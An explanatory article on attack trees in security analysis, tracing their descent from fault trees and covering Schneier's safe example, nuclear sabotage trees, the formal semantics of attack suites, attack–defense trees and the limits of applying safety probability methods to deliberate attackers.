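# Attack trees: fault tree analysis adapted to deliberate attackers

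## What an attack tree is and how it grew out of fault trees

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the steps that would achieve it branch out below. Some steps are alternatives, while others must be carried out together. Security analysts draw these trees to find the cheapest or easiest way in and to decide which defenses are worth the cost. They borrowed the form from safety engineers, who had used fault trees since the 1960s to work out how a missile or a nuclear plant might fail by accident.

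### The fault tree

Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, devised the fault tree in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. Varnado and Ortiz, in *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (1979), describe it as a logic diagram of the combinations of component and subsystem faults that can lead to one specified, unwanted event. The analyst writes that event at the top, lists what could directly cause it, and does the same for each cause, stopping at events too basic to be worth dividing.

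Take a hospital ward that runs on mains electricity and has a diesel generator in reserve:

- The ward loses power (AND)
  - The mains supply fails
  - The generator does not start (OR)
    - The fuel tank is empty
    - The starter battery is flat

The loss of power is the root. It is an AND node, which means it happens only if all its children happen, so the ward has power as long as either supply works. The generator's failure is an OR node, which happens if any of its children happens. The three events with nothing beneath them are leaves. Two combinations of leaves cut the ward's power: a mains failure with an empty tank, and a mains failure with a flat battery. Safety engineers call each combination a minimal cut set, because it is no longer enough to cause the loss of power if any of its leaves is missing.

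The tree can also be used to calculate the probability of the root event. Suppose that on a given day the mains fail with probability 0.01, the tank is empty with probability 0.02 and the battery is flat with probability 0.05, and that these events are independent. The generator then fails to start with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 0.069. Multiplying by 0.01 for the mains gives about 0.0007 for the root, or seven days in ten thousand.

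A saboteur could attack the same ward by cutting the mains cable and either draining the tank or disconnecting the battery. The tree keeps its shape, and the same two pairs of leaves cause the failure, though a security analyst would call each pair a minimal attack. The engineer wanted to know how often the leaves coincide, whereas the ward's guards want to know which pair the saboteur would choose and what it would cost him.

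### Schneier's safe

The best-known attack tree shows ways to open a safe. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) published it in *Attack Trees*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. The attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed badly so that it opens easily later. Only learning the combination has further branches. The attacker can find the combination written down, or use bribery, blackmail, threats or eavesdropping to get it from someone who knows it. Eavesdropping is the only AND node in the tree, because the attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the holder to say the combination aloud.

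Schneier's earlier patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), gives a full set of values for the same tree. In the patent, a threat costs $20,000 and a bribe $60,000, but the article swaps these two values. The table uses the article's values for bribes and threats and the patent's for everything else. Schneier made up all the figures for illustration.

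| Leaf | Possible? | Special equipment? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the lock | No | Yes | $30,000 |
| Cut open the safe | Yes | Yes | $10,000 |
| Get the installer to fit it badly | No | No | $100,000 |
| Find the combination written down | No | No | $75,000 |
| Bribe someone who knows it | Yes | No | $20,000 |
| Blackmail someone who knows it | No | No | $100,000 |
| Threaten someone who knows it | No | No | $60,000 |
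| Listen to a conversation | Yes | Yes | $20,000 |
| Get the holder to state the combination | No | No | $40,000 |

The simplest calculation uses the possible/impossible labels. An OR node is possible if any child is, an AND node only if every child is. Eavesdropping therefore fails: the attacker can listen, but he cannot get the holder to speak. Two attacks survive to the root, cutting the safe open and bribing someone for the combination. (The labels and the costs are separate exercises, which is why picking the lock can be impossible in one column and cost $30,000 in another.)

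The analyst calculates costs up the same tree using a different rule. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, since the attacker needs only one, and an AND node takes the sum, since the attacker needs all of them. Eavesdropping costs $20,000 plus $40,000, or $60,000. Getting the combination from a person costs $20,000, the price of the bribe. Learning the combination by any means also costs $20,000, because finding it written down would cost $75,000. At the root, the analyst compares that $20,000 with $30,000 for the lock, $10,000 for cutting and $100,000 for the installer, so the cheapest way to open the safe costs $10,000. If the contents are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore any attack that costs at least that much. This removes blackmail and the installer, leaving six of the tree's eight minimal attacks.

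An analyst can also combine two properties, for example to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. This rules out cutting, lock-picking and eavesdropping, and leaves the bribe as the cheapest attack, at $20,000. Schneier then considers a countermeasure in which the owner pays the holder of the combination more, so that a successful bribe costs $80,000. The cost at the root rises only to $60,000, because it is now cheaper to hire thugs to threaten the holder.

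The owner has thus raised the cost of bribery by $60,000, which gives him $40,000 of protection against an attacker without tools. It gives him none against an attacker with a cutting torch, who can still open the safe for $10,000. With the patent's figures, the raise would be useless even against the attacker without tools, who would have preferred threats to bribery from the start. The value of this countermeasure depends on two guesses about prices, and such guesses are usually the weakest part of real trees.

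The cost at the root also depends on who is attacking. Schneier says the analyst must consider the attacker's skill, access, money and aversion to risk along with the tree. Organized criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. Terrorists may be willing to die. Bored graduate students who probe a system for sport usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. Each type of attacker rules out different leaves, which changes the cost at the root. The safe is "a $10,000 safe" only for an attacker with tools. The cheapest attack costs $20,000 for an attacker without tools, and $75,000 for one who also shrinks from bribery, blackmail and threats and must hope to find the combination on a slip of paper.

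Schneier had more trouble with probabilities than with costs. In the patent he assigns each leaf a chance of success, such as 80% for cutting and 70% for picking the lock, and proposes to multiply at AND nodes and add at OR nodes as long as the children are independent. Multiplying is correct, but adding works only for events that exclude one another, and with his own figures it puts the root at 262%. The formula from the hospital ward example gives 98%, the chance that at least one route works for an attacker who tries them all. Schneier also usefully separates the chance that an attack succeeds from the chance that the attacker attempts it. The chances of an attempt must add up to 100% across the children of an OR node if the attacker will choose exactly one.

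### Trees of deliberate acts before Schneier

Nuclear engineers were already drawing trees of deliberate acts in the 1970s. Erdmann and Fullwood (1975), in *On the Use of Fault and Decision Tree Analyses*, applied fault trees to industrial sabotage at a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. In 1979, Varnado and Ortiz at Sandia Laboratories did the same for power reactors. The root of their tree is a release of radioactive material, and the leaves are single acts of sabotage, such as disabling a pump or severing a pipe. To cause a release through core melt, a saboteur has to breach three barriers, which the tree joins with an AND node: the fuel cladding, the coolant system boundary and the containment building.

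Analysts turned the tree into a logical equation in which each term is a combination of acts sufficient for the sabotage to succeed. A reactor's equation is likely to have millions of terms. They then replaced each act with the place where someone could carry it out, and the equation shrank to about a hundred terms or fewer, because a saboteur can do many things from the same room. Negating that equation gives the sets of rooms whose protection would block every combination, and the analyst can pick the smallest set or the cheapest to guard. *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980) reports that by 1980 analysts had studied about 30 plants with sabotage fault trees.

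These are attack trees under another name, but they include little about the attacker. Varnado and Ortiz did not label the leaves with the money or skill each act would require, and they assumed that the saboteur would perform his acts in whatever order could cause a significant release. These simplifications are sensible for a regulator who wants to know which doors to lock, but they would not help the owner of the safe.

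In computer security, attack trees began with Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories, where fault trees had also originated. He presented "threat logic trees" at NIST's *14th National Computer Security Conference* (1991). Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer's *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2014), a survey of more than 30 related methods, describes threat logic trees as the first graphical technique for modeling attacks. It takes their similarity to fault trees as a sign that graphical security modeling has its roots in safety. Outside computing, "first" is too strong, because the sabotage trees came earlier.

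The root of Weiss's example is the goal of obtaining administrator privileges on a Unix system. The attacker can reach the system console by breaking into the computer center, entering it as an unwatched guest, or corrupting the operator. Other routes lead to the administrator's password. The attacker can look over the administrator's shoulder, corrupt him, plant a Trojan horse in his account, or obtain the password file and try to guess a password in it. Much of the method's appeal is that even this small tree covers burglary and bribery as well as computing, whereas a list of software flaws would have missed half of it. Weiss also included the bottom-up calculation, in which the analyst gives each leaf a value and combines the children's values at each node up to the root.

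Edward Amoroso took up the idea in his textbook *Fundamentals of Computer Security Technology* (1994), calling the diagrams threat trees. In *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, the security engineer Adam Shostack counts the book among the better-known early attempts to give threat modeling some structure. Amoroso had come across the trees on a project with colleagues from defense and intelligence, according to *Attack Tree Origins*, a short history by Amenaza, a company that sells attack tree software.

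*Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) publicly reported the work of a group sponsored by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Chris Salter and Jim Wallner worked for the NSA, Sami Saydjari worked for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Schneier was the fourth author. Their method describes each adversary by resources, access and tolerance for risk, maps the system's vulnerabilities over its whole life cycle, and then matches adversaries to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as a threat only if some adversary has the means and the inclination to exploit it, and only those attacks call for countermeasures. The reactor studies had left out this kind of attacker. The same reasoning underlies Schneier's examples of graduate students and terrorists a year later.

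### Who named it, and what Schneier added

Kordy and colleagues credit the name "attack trees" to the 1998 workshop paper and note that other writers often credit Schneier alone. Schneier filed his patent application on 23 December 1996, some 21 months before the workshop, and the US patent office granted it on 15 December 1998, three months after the workshop. The patent uses the phrase "attack tree" throughout, including in its claims. American law does not let an applicant add new matter after filing, so the 1996 text certainly contained the method and very probably the name. But the patent office at that time kept applications secret until it granted them, so the workshop paper made the name public first.

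Schneier was an author of both documents, so the common attribution to him is less unfair than it looks, but neither proves that he coined the term. His co-authors at the NSA may have been using it in conversation for years, and Amenaza places the invention of attack trees in classified work of the late 1980s or early 1990s. That is plausible, but no dated document supports it. It rests on the sponsorship, Amoroso's recollection and the fact that secret research is generally slow to reach print.

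The patent has a stronger claim to the name "attack tree" than to the method. Its first claim covers a computer that stores a logic tree, receives values for the leaves and computes a value for the root, which is Weiss's calculation done by computer. Further claims extend to safety and reliability, on the reasoning that an accident is an attack with entropy as the attacker. Read plainly, these claims cover computerized fault trees, and Varnado and Ortiz had already mentioned computer codes for fault trees in 1979. Schneier's list of books and handbooks includes neither Weiss nor Amoroso. Schneier later assigned the patent to his company, Counterpane Internet Security, and it then passed to the telecommunications group BT. It has since expired.

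His real additions concern what an analyst does with a tree once it exists. He let a node carry several attributes, so that an analyst could use one tree to answer many questions about many different attackers. He also made trees reusable, so that someone analyzing a bank can plug in the root value of the safe's tree without knowing anything about safes. The patent also allows countermeasures as nodes, with attacks on the countermeasures beneath them, which later researchers developed into attack–defense trees. It includes leaves for attacks nobody has thought of yet, which can appear only under OR nodes, as further alternatives. The analyst is to assign them a low cost if he has spent little time looking for other attacks and a high cost if he has searched hard. This number is odd because it measures the analyst's diligence but is treated as a property of the safe, though it at least reminds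 readers that the tree is incomplete.

Schneier also made the method popular. He lectured on it at security conferences in the late 1990s, and his 1999 article introduced it to working programmers with example trees for a safe and then for PGP, the e-mail encryption program many of them used. Weiss and Amoroso had already published openly, contrary to the suggestion in Amenaza's history that attack trees might never have left the classified world without Schneier. He called the method formal, but he explained AND and OR in ordinary prose and never defined when two trees describe the same attacks. Sjouke Mauw and Martijn Oostdijk supplied that definition in 2005.

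## What an attack tree means formally, without and with defenses

Two analysts can draw different trees for the same attack. Suppose a thief learns a password by watching its owner type it. One analyst divides this into preparing the victim (approaching him and making small talk) and watching the keystrokes. Another divides it into approaching the victim and collecting the password (making small talk and watching the keystrokes). The trees have different shapes, but their leaves are the same three actions. Schneier's article gives no rule for deciding whether two such trees are equivalent.

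Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), use this example to show what the informal version lacked. They also ask whether an attack is only a collection of steps or has internal structure, which attributes an analyst can calculate bottom-up, and when branches that fail some test can be deleted. Common sense can settle these questions for a small tree sketched on a whiteboard, but not for someone programming an attack tree tool.

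### The attacks that a tree describes

Mauw and Oostdijk define an attack as a non-empty multiset of leaves, which records which steps the attacker performs and how many times, but not their order. They treat the set of all attacks in the tree, called the attack suite, as the tree's entire meaning. In their view, the nodes between the root and the leaves only show how the analyst worked. Leaving out the order loses more information than leaving out these nodes, and *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) extends the definition to steps that must follow one another.

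Three rules give the suite of every node, starting from the leaves:

- A leaf has one attack, which contains that leaf once.
- An OR node has all the attacks of all its children (the union of their suites).
- An AND node has one attack for every way of picking one attack from each child and pooling their leaves.

Mauw and Oostdijk apply the rules to a tree for getting a free lunch:

- Get a free lunch (OR)
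  - Eat and run (AND)
    - Order a meal
    - Leave the restaurant (OR)
      - Climb out of the bathroom window
      - Run
  - Have another customer pay (OR)
    - Promise to pay him back
    - Trick him (AND)
      - Offer to pay his bill
      - Tell the waiter that he is paying yours
      - Wave, so that he waves back
  - Pretend to work there (OR)
    - Ask the chef for a meal for some table
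    - Skim the plates (AND)
      - Wait on customers
      - Take a little food from each
      - Find a quiet place to eat

Leaving the restaurant has two attacks, {window} and {run}. Eating and running is an AND node, so each of its attacks combines the order with one exit, giving {order, window} and {order, run}. The branch for the other customer has the attacks {promise} and {offer, tell waiter, wave}, and the branch for the pretended job has {ask chef} and {wait, take food, quiet place}. The root is an OR node, so its suite consists of these six attacks.

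Suites can be far larger than their trees. An AND node over ten OR nodes with two leaves each has only 20 leaves but 1,024 attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk therefore also give two rules for rearranging a tree directly. The lifting rule applies where one AND node sits beneath another: the analyst removes the lower node and attaches its children to the upper one. The splitting rule applies where an OR node sits beneath an AND node: the analyst replaces the AND node with several alternative copies, one for each option. Lifting turns both password trees into one AND node with three leaves. Splitting turns "order, and leave by the window or by running" into "order and leave by the window, or order and run". (Two rules are enough because Mauw and Oostdijk treat every alternative as an AND node, even if it has only one child.)

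The rules are sound, so applying them in either direction never changes the suite. They are also complete, so they can turn any tree into any other tree with the same suite. Completeness follows because repeatedly lifting and splitting a tree always ends in the same flat tree, a list of attacks directly beneath the root. Two trees with the same suite flatten to the same list, so an analyst can turn one into the other by flattening the first and then reversing the steps that flatten the second. A software tool that offers these two operations can let its users reorganize a tree without losing or adding attacks.

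### When bottom-up calculation works

An attribute domain consists of a set of possible values, an operation for OR nodes and an operation for AND nodes. Both operations must give the same result whatever the order and grouping of the children. The analyst finds the value of a suite by combining the leaf values within each attack using the AND operation, then combining the resulting attack values using the OR operation. Bottom-up calculation is a shortcut that avoids writing out the suite.

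Mauw and Oostdijk's condition for the shortcut is that the AND operation (∧) distributes over the OR operation (∨), so that x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z). This equation states the splitting rule algebraically. If it fails, splitting a node changes the answer even though the attacks are the same.

The cost of the cheapest attack is the same whether it is calculated bottom-up from the tree or directly from the attack suite. Suppose ordering a meal costs 12, leaving by the window costs the diner 8 in torn clothes, and running costs 3. The bottom-up calculation gives 12 + min(8, 3) = 15, and the suite gives min(12 + 8, 12 + 3) = 15.

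For the total cost of defending against every attack, the bottom-up calculation can disagree with the attack suite. To stop a single attack, the restaurant needs to prevent only the step that costs least to block, so the AND operation is the minimum. It must stop every attack, so the OR operation is the sum. Suppose it costs 4 to demand payment with the order, 5 to bar the window and 6 to post a doorman. The bottom-up calculation gives min(4, 5 + 6) = 4, but adding the costs for the attacks in the suite gives min(4, 5) + min(4, 6) = 8.

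Mauw and Oostdijk conclude that nobody can calculate such an attribute bottom-up. But in this example the bottom-up answer is more sensible, because a single payment rule stops both attacks and the suite calculation counts its cost twice. Bottom-up calculation finds the cheapest defense on any tree in which each leaf appears only once. But an analyst who flattens the tree first will repeat the order in two branches and get 8. The formula's result therefore depends on how the analyst draws the tree, which is a good reason for a software tool to reject it.

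Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012) later found in *Attack–Defense Trees* that distributivity isn't enough, because the OR operation must also return x when given x twice. OR(a, a) and the single leaf a have the same suite, since a set can't contain the same attack twice, but an analyst who adds at OR nodes would give OR(a, a) double the value. Taking the minimum at OR nodes meets this condition, but adding at OR nodes and multiplying at AND nodes doesn't, even though multiplication distributes over addition. The 2005 paper had left out the relevant proof for lack of space.

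Pruning a tree also needs a condition. Schneier removed the nodes that cost more than the safe's contents. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that such pruning is valid if an AND node can pass the test only when all its children pass, and an OR node only when at least one child passes. "Costs less than $100,000" meets this condition, but "does not cost exactly 10" does not. If each step of the password theft costs 5, an analyst using the second test deletes "prepare the victim", which costs 10, and keeps only the step of watching keystrokes. The analyst would delete nothing from the flat version of the same tree.

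### Steps that serve two branches

Some steps help the attacker in more than one part of the tree. An example is AND(OR(x, y), OR(y, z)), where x and z cost 4 each and the shared node y costs 5. Each OR node costs 4, so the bottom-up calculation gives 8, which is correct if the attacker has to pay for y each time he uses it. The four attacks are then {x, y} at 9, {x, z} at 8, {y, y} at 10 and {y, z} at 9. But if doing y once serves both branches, {y} is a complete attack and costs 5.

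Both readings have uses. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an office where an intruder must pass a turnstile and a locked door. He can forge a badge that works on either for $100, or he can distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. If one badge opens both, the cheapest attack is to forge it for $100. If he needs a new badge each time, the cheapest attack is to distract the guard and follow an employee, for $110.

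The diagram alone doesn't show which reading applies. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) reports that researchers still differ on whether a leaf is an action or a subgoal. The difference matters here because forging a badge is an action the attacker can perform twice, while having a working badge is a subgoal that, once achieved, is met for both doors.

Mauw and Oostdijk chose to count a step's cost each time the step occurs in an attack, so they needed multisets. They note that ordinary sets would also work if the AND operation returned x when given x twice. This rules out adding costs but allows taking the highest skill among the steps, so an analyst using sets can still calculate bottom-up the least skill needed for an attack.

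The bottom-up method gives wrong results for reusable steps because it keeps only one number for each node. In the x, y, z example, it assigns a cost of 4 to each OR node but doesn't record that y would achieve both. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg keep the lowest cost of every combination of results: 0 for neither node, 4 for the left one, 4 for the right one and 5 for both. The AND node requires both, so its cost is 5. Their framework covers both readings, but the list doubles in length with each additional node whose result the analyst must track.

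Probably no method can avoid such growth in every case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when steps are shared, which means that no known method is fast on all such trees. Their proof starts from a classic logic puzzle, which is to set variables to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, such as "p is true or q is false". A tree can encode the puzzle by having one leaf for each variable being true and another for it being false. The root then requires at least one leaf for each variable and, for each condition, at least one leaf that meets it. With 50 variables, an attack with exactly 50 leaves exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

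Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle ordinary cases with a binary decision diagram, a technique that they adapted from fault tree analysis. The diagram is a flowchart that asks whether the attacker performs each leaf, always in the same order, and merges identical parts. For the x, y, z example it can run as follows:

1. Does he do y? If yes, he succeeds. If no, go to 2.
2. Does he do x? If yes, go to 3. If no, he fails.
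3. Does he do z? If yes, he succeeds. If no, he fails.

The program works backwards from the outcomes, giving success a cost of 0 and failure a cost of infinity. The cost at each question is either the cost after a no, or the leaf's cost plus the cost after a yes, whichever is lower. Question 3 therefore costs 4, question 2 costs 4 + 4 = 8, and question 1 costs min(8, 5) = 5. Since no path asks about y twice, the program never counts its cost twice.

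The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the flowchart. In the worst case that size is exponential in the number of leaves, though in practice it is usually much smaller. The size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard. The method requires that an extra step never improves an attack's value. This is true of cost but not of damage, because an extra step can add to the harm.

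The table shows how bottom-up calculation fares for five attributes.

| Attribute | At an OR node | At an AND node | Unaffected by redrawing the tree? | Correct with reusable steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest attack | Smallest | Sum | Yes | No |
| Least skill needed | Smallest | Largest | Yes | Yes |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | Smallest | Largest | Yes | Yes |
| Greatest damage | Largest | Sum | Yes | No |
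| Cost of stopping every attack | Sum | Smallest | No | No |

### Adding the defender

In a plain attack tree, only the attacker acts. An analyst can raise the price of a leaf, as Schneier did with the bribe, but can't show the defense that raised it or the attacker's way around that defense. To show both, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues introduced attack–defense trees in *Foundations of attack-defense trees* (2010) and developed them further in a 2012 article.

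An attack–defense tree has attack nodes and defense nodes. Children of the same type as their parent break it down through AND or OR, as before. A node may also have one child of the opposite type, which is a countermeasure against it. That countermeasure can have its own countermeasure, and so on to any depth. The root may be either type.

The 2012 article illustrates this with a data center whose owner wants to keep customers' data confidential. Burglars can defeat the locks, so the owner hires a security guard. But the guard carries keys to every room, which makes him a target:

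- Employ a security guard (defense)
  - Countermeasure: defeat the guard (attack, OR)
    - Bribe him
    - Overpower him (AND)
      - Outnumber him
      - Use weapons
    - Steal his keys
    - Countermeasure: install video cameras (defense)

The simplest way to read such a tree is as a statement in logic. An attack with a countermeasure succeeds if the attack happens and the countermeasure does not, and the same rule applies to a defense that an attack can counter. This branch therefore becomes "guard and not (defeated and not cameras)". The guard protects the building if the owner employs him and either nobody defeats him or there are cameras. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer show in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees* that, under this reading, trees with defenses are no harder to analyze than plain attack trees.

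A camera may catch some thieves and miss others, so true and false are crude values for it. Kordy and colleagues also allow scales with more than two values, such as ineffective, partly effective and fully effective. AND takes the lower value, OR takes the higher, and "not" reverses the scale. If the guard and the bribe are fully effective but the cameras are only partly effective, the whole branch is partly effective.

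Neither version counts repetitions. Kordy and colleagues give the example of an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. The number of doors doesn't affect whether the attack is possible, but it does affect how long the attack takes. They therefore let the analyst choose the semantics, meaning the rule for which trees count as equivalent, to suit the question being asked.

For questions about cost and time, Kordy and colleagues extend Mauw and Oostdijk's multisets. Each entry in the suite lists what the root's owner must do and what the other side must not do. The guard branch has three entries. In the first, the owner succeeds with a guard and cameras, whatever the burglars try. The other two use a guard alone and require that the burglars use no bribe and steal no keys. One also requires that they not outnumber the guard, and the other that they carry no weapons.

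Calculating the cheapest attack also requires a cost for each defense. Kordy and colleagues set it to infinity, since the attacker can't pay the defender to leave the defense out. Suppose attack A costs 10, a defense blocks A, attack B defeats that defense for 15, and an alternative attack C costs 20. The attacker can get past the defense only with B, so getting past it costs min(∞, 15) = 15, and using A costs 10 + 15 = 25. At the root, the analyst compares this with C and gets min(25, 20) = 20. Without the defense, the cheapest attack would be A at 10.

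The defense makes A more expensive by 15, but it raises the attacker's minimum cost by only 10, from 10 to 20, because the attacker switches to C. Even a perfect defense against A, one that B could not defeat, would leave the cheapest attack at 20. An owner with more money should spend it on defending against C.

### Budgets and the order of moves

The infinite cost means that the analyst treats every defense in the tree as already in place, which is fine for judging a finished building but not for deciding which defenses to buy. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, point out that this assumption amounts to giving the defender an unlimited budget. They give each defense a cost and have the defender choose first. The attacker then sees the chosen defenses and picks the cheapest attack that still works.

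The result is a list of pairs, each showing what the defender spends and what the attacker must then spend. The program discards any pair if another costs the defender no more and the attacker no less. The remaining pairs form the Pareto front. If the defense against A costs 3, the front for the previous example is (0, 10) and (3, 20).

Copae and colleagues tested the method on an existing tree about stealing money from a bank account, by card or online. Phishing appears in two places, because it can yield both the username and the password. If the thief must phish twice, the front is (0, 90), (30, 150) and (50, 165). With no defenses, he goes to a cash machine and spends 90. If the customer spends 30 on covering the keypad, the thief switches to online banking, which costs him 150. If the customer spends another 20 on text-message authentication, the thief returns to the cash machine and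 uses a camera to defeat the keypad cover, which costs him 165. The earlier method gives only 165. None of the three pairs involves strong passwords, so on these figures they would be a waste of money.

If one round of phishing yields both the username and the password, the front becomes (0, 80), (20, 90) and (50, 140). A customer with 30 to spend can then raise the thief's cost only to 90, not 150. The choice between the two readings of a shared node changes how much protection the same budget buys. The costs are invented, but a single round seems more realistic, since a fake login page usually asks for both credentials.

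For trees with shared nodes, Copae and colleagues again use binary decision diagrams, with all the questions about defenses before those about attacks. On random examples with 300 to 325 nodes, this took about 1,000 seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second for trees without shared nodes. In the worst case, the front itself grows exponentially with the number of defenses.

Defenses that react during the attack don't fit a model in which the defender moves only once, at the start. The cameras in the data center, for example, let someone see a bribe and respond, but don't physically prevent it. Kordy and colleagues note in their survey that a related method, attack countermeasure trees, separates detecting an attack from limiting its effects, whereas attack–defense trees use the same defense node for both.

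*Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (2022) addresses the order of events more directly and distinguishes two meanings of a successful attack. Under its path semantics, an attack is successful if some sequence of events leads to the goal, even if the attacker needs luck. Under its strategy semantics, the attacker must have a plan that works however the opponent responds. A burglar who gets in only if the guard happens to look away has an attack under path semantics but not under strategy semantics.

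## Where the parallel with fault trees holds and where it fails

In his patent, Schneier claims that the safety of a system is its security "with entropy as the attacker". On this view an accident is the work of an unintelligent opponent who breaks things at random, and one analysis serves for both. If he is right, security analysts can take over decades of fault tree methods and software unchanged. The claim depends on several conditions:

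- The same combinations of leaves bring about the root, whether they happen by accident or on purpose.
- Analysts can combine the leaves' probabilities by the same rules.
- They can find out what those probabilities are.
- The leaves are as independent of one another during an attack as in ordinary use.
- Timing affects accidents and attacks in the same way.

The condition about combinations holds for basic trees, but the other conditions hold only for some attackers, and often not for the ones an owner worries about most.

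### The shared logic

Basic attack trees and fault trees are mathematically the same, as Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga show in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* with the example of a wooden gate. The gate gives way if its planks rot or its hinges rust through, and the hinges rust through only if they are iron, the air is damp and enough time passes. A burglar can breach the same gate by cracking the planks, or by dislodging the hinges if the alloy is fragile and he has a crowbar and the strength to use it. The fault tree and the attack tree both have the form OR(a, AND(b, c, d)).

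They give both kinds of tree one definition and one function, which takes any set of leaves and returns true if that set brings about the root. Adding a leaf to a set that already works never stops it from working, so the minimal sets determine the whole function. Minimal cut sets and minimal attacks are therefore the same thing. (Mauw and Oostdijk's attack suites contain a little more, because they record repeated steps and keep attacks that include a superfluous one.)

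Engineers look first at the smallest minimal cut sets, and Budde and colleagues recommend the same for attacks, but this habit transfers badly. Size is a good guide to danger only if the leaves are rare and independent, because three such failures hardly ever coincide. An attacker carries out the steps deliberately, so an attack that needs three easy steps is still easy.

### Probability when someone chooses

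Suppose a burglar gets over a garden wall with probability 0.7. He can then pick the lock, which works with probability 0.5, or force a window, which works with probability 0.3. If he has time for only one, he picks the lock, and his chance of getting in is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. An engineer who treated the same figures as failure probabilities would calculate 0.5 + 0.3 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65 for the OR node and 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 for the root. Budde and colleagues give an example with the same two results.

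The engineer counts every cause because all the components are running at once and any of them may fail. Security analysts usually take the largest value at an OR node, assuming that the attacker will choose his most promising option. Neither rule suits every attacker. A burglar who tries the window after failing to get past the lock succeeds with probability 0.455, the same figure the engineer's rule gives, provided that his first attempt doesn't wake anyone. The engineer's rule therefore fits attackers who can easily retry, as many can against software, better than it fits a burglar.

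The choice of rule also matters for Schneier's safe. An attacker who tries every route has a 98% chance of opening it. The chance falls to 80% for an attacker who tries only the best route, and to 53% for one who picks a single route according to the frequencies the patent lists.

The fault tree rule overestimates the risk from an attacker with one attempt, which is cautious but can still mislead a defender. If ten independent routes each work 10% of the time, the rule gives a total of 65%, but an attacker who can try only one has a 10% chance. Closing nine of the routes would cut the calculated risk to 10% without reducing that attacker's chance of success.

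### Missing data and shared causes

Engineers can estimate a pump's mean time to failure and use it to schedule inspections and replacements. But Budde and colleagues think the probabilities of attack steps are very hard to know, partly because undiscovered vulnerabilities may raise them. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues add in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* that records of past attacks have little value, since hackers keep changing their targets and strategies.

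That is right about a determined attacker with one target, but too sweeping for common crimes against many similar targets, where past frequencies do help predict next year's. The defender's decisions also change the figures. If he fits a better lock, burglars may turn to the window, whereas replacing a valve doesn't make a pump fail more often.

A different problem is that fault trees and attack trees both assume independent leaves, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) note in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*. If a door has two identical locks that each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both locks fail together 0.01% of the time. But if a master key opens both locks and one intruder in a thousand has it, the probability rises elevenfold, to about 0.11%.

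Accidents have shared causes too. A flood can ruin both locks, and some fault trees include a special node for one event that makes several components fail. Engineers add such causes to correct a calculation that was already roughly right. An attacker, however, looks for the master key because it opens both locks, so an analyst who leaves it out misses the main attack.

An attacker can also wait for an accident before acting. Schneier mentions a bank that someone can rob only during an accidental fire. Kolb and colleagues report that the developers of one combined model argue that an attack is very unlikely to do harm if it also requires several improbable failures. This is true of an attacker who strikes at a random moment. In the hospital ward, where the mains fail on 1% of days, a saboteur who disables the generator for one day has a 1% chance of cutting the power. If he can watch the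 mains and disable the generator as soon as they fail, he has a 97% chance of an opportunity within a year.

### Doing things in order

The components of a machine age at the same time, so an AND node in a fault tree fails when its last component does. Budde and colleagues give its mean time to failure as the longest of its children's mean times. This is a simplification. If two components fail at a constant rate, each after ten years on average, the mean time until both have failed is 15 years rather than ten.

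A lone burglar who needs 10 minutes to deactivate an alarm and 5 to silence a dog takes 15 minutes, because he can't do both at once. With an accomplice, he takes 10. An ordinary AND node doesn't show which case applies, so later attack trees have a sequential AND node. Its children must happen one after another, so its time is the sum of theirs.

Fault trees also have a node for order, the priority AND, which fails only if its children fail from left to right. For example, if the switch that brings in a spare pump breaks before the main pump does, the spare never starts, but if the switch breaks afterwards, the spare is already running. Budde and colleagues point out that the priority AND checks the order in which events happen, while the sequential AND starts each step only after the previous one is complete. Attack steps also tend to have a minimum and a maximum duration instead of a failure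 rate, and some models separate a step's start time from its duration.

### Calculating what pays

One reply to these difficulties is to keep the tree and put the attacker's decision into the calculation. Ahto Buldas and colleagues did this in 2006, with a model that researchers later applied to electronic voting. Each leaf has a cost, a probability of success, and the penalties the attacker can expect if the step succeeds and if it fails. The tree as a whole has a gain, which the attacker receives if he reaches the root. His expected profit is:

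probability × gain − cost − probability × penalty for success − (1 − probability) × penalty for failure

At an OR node the attacker takes the child with the higher profit. If the profit at the root is zero or less, a rational attacker does not attack.

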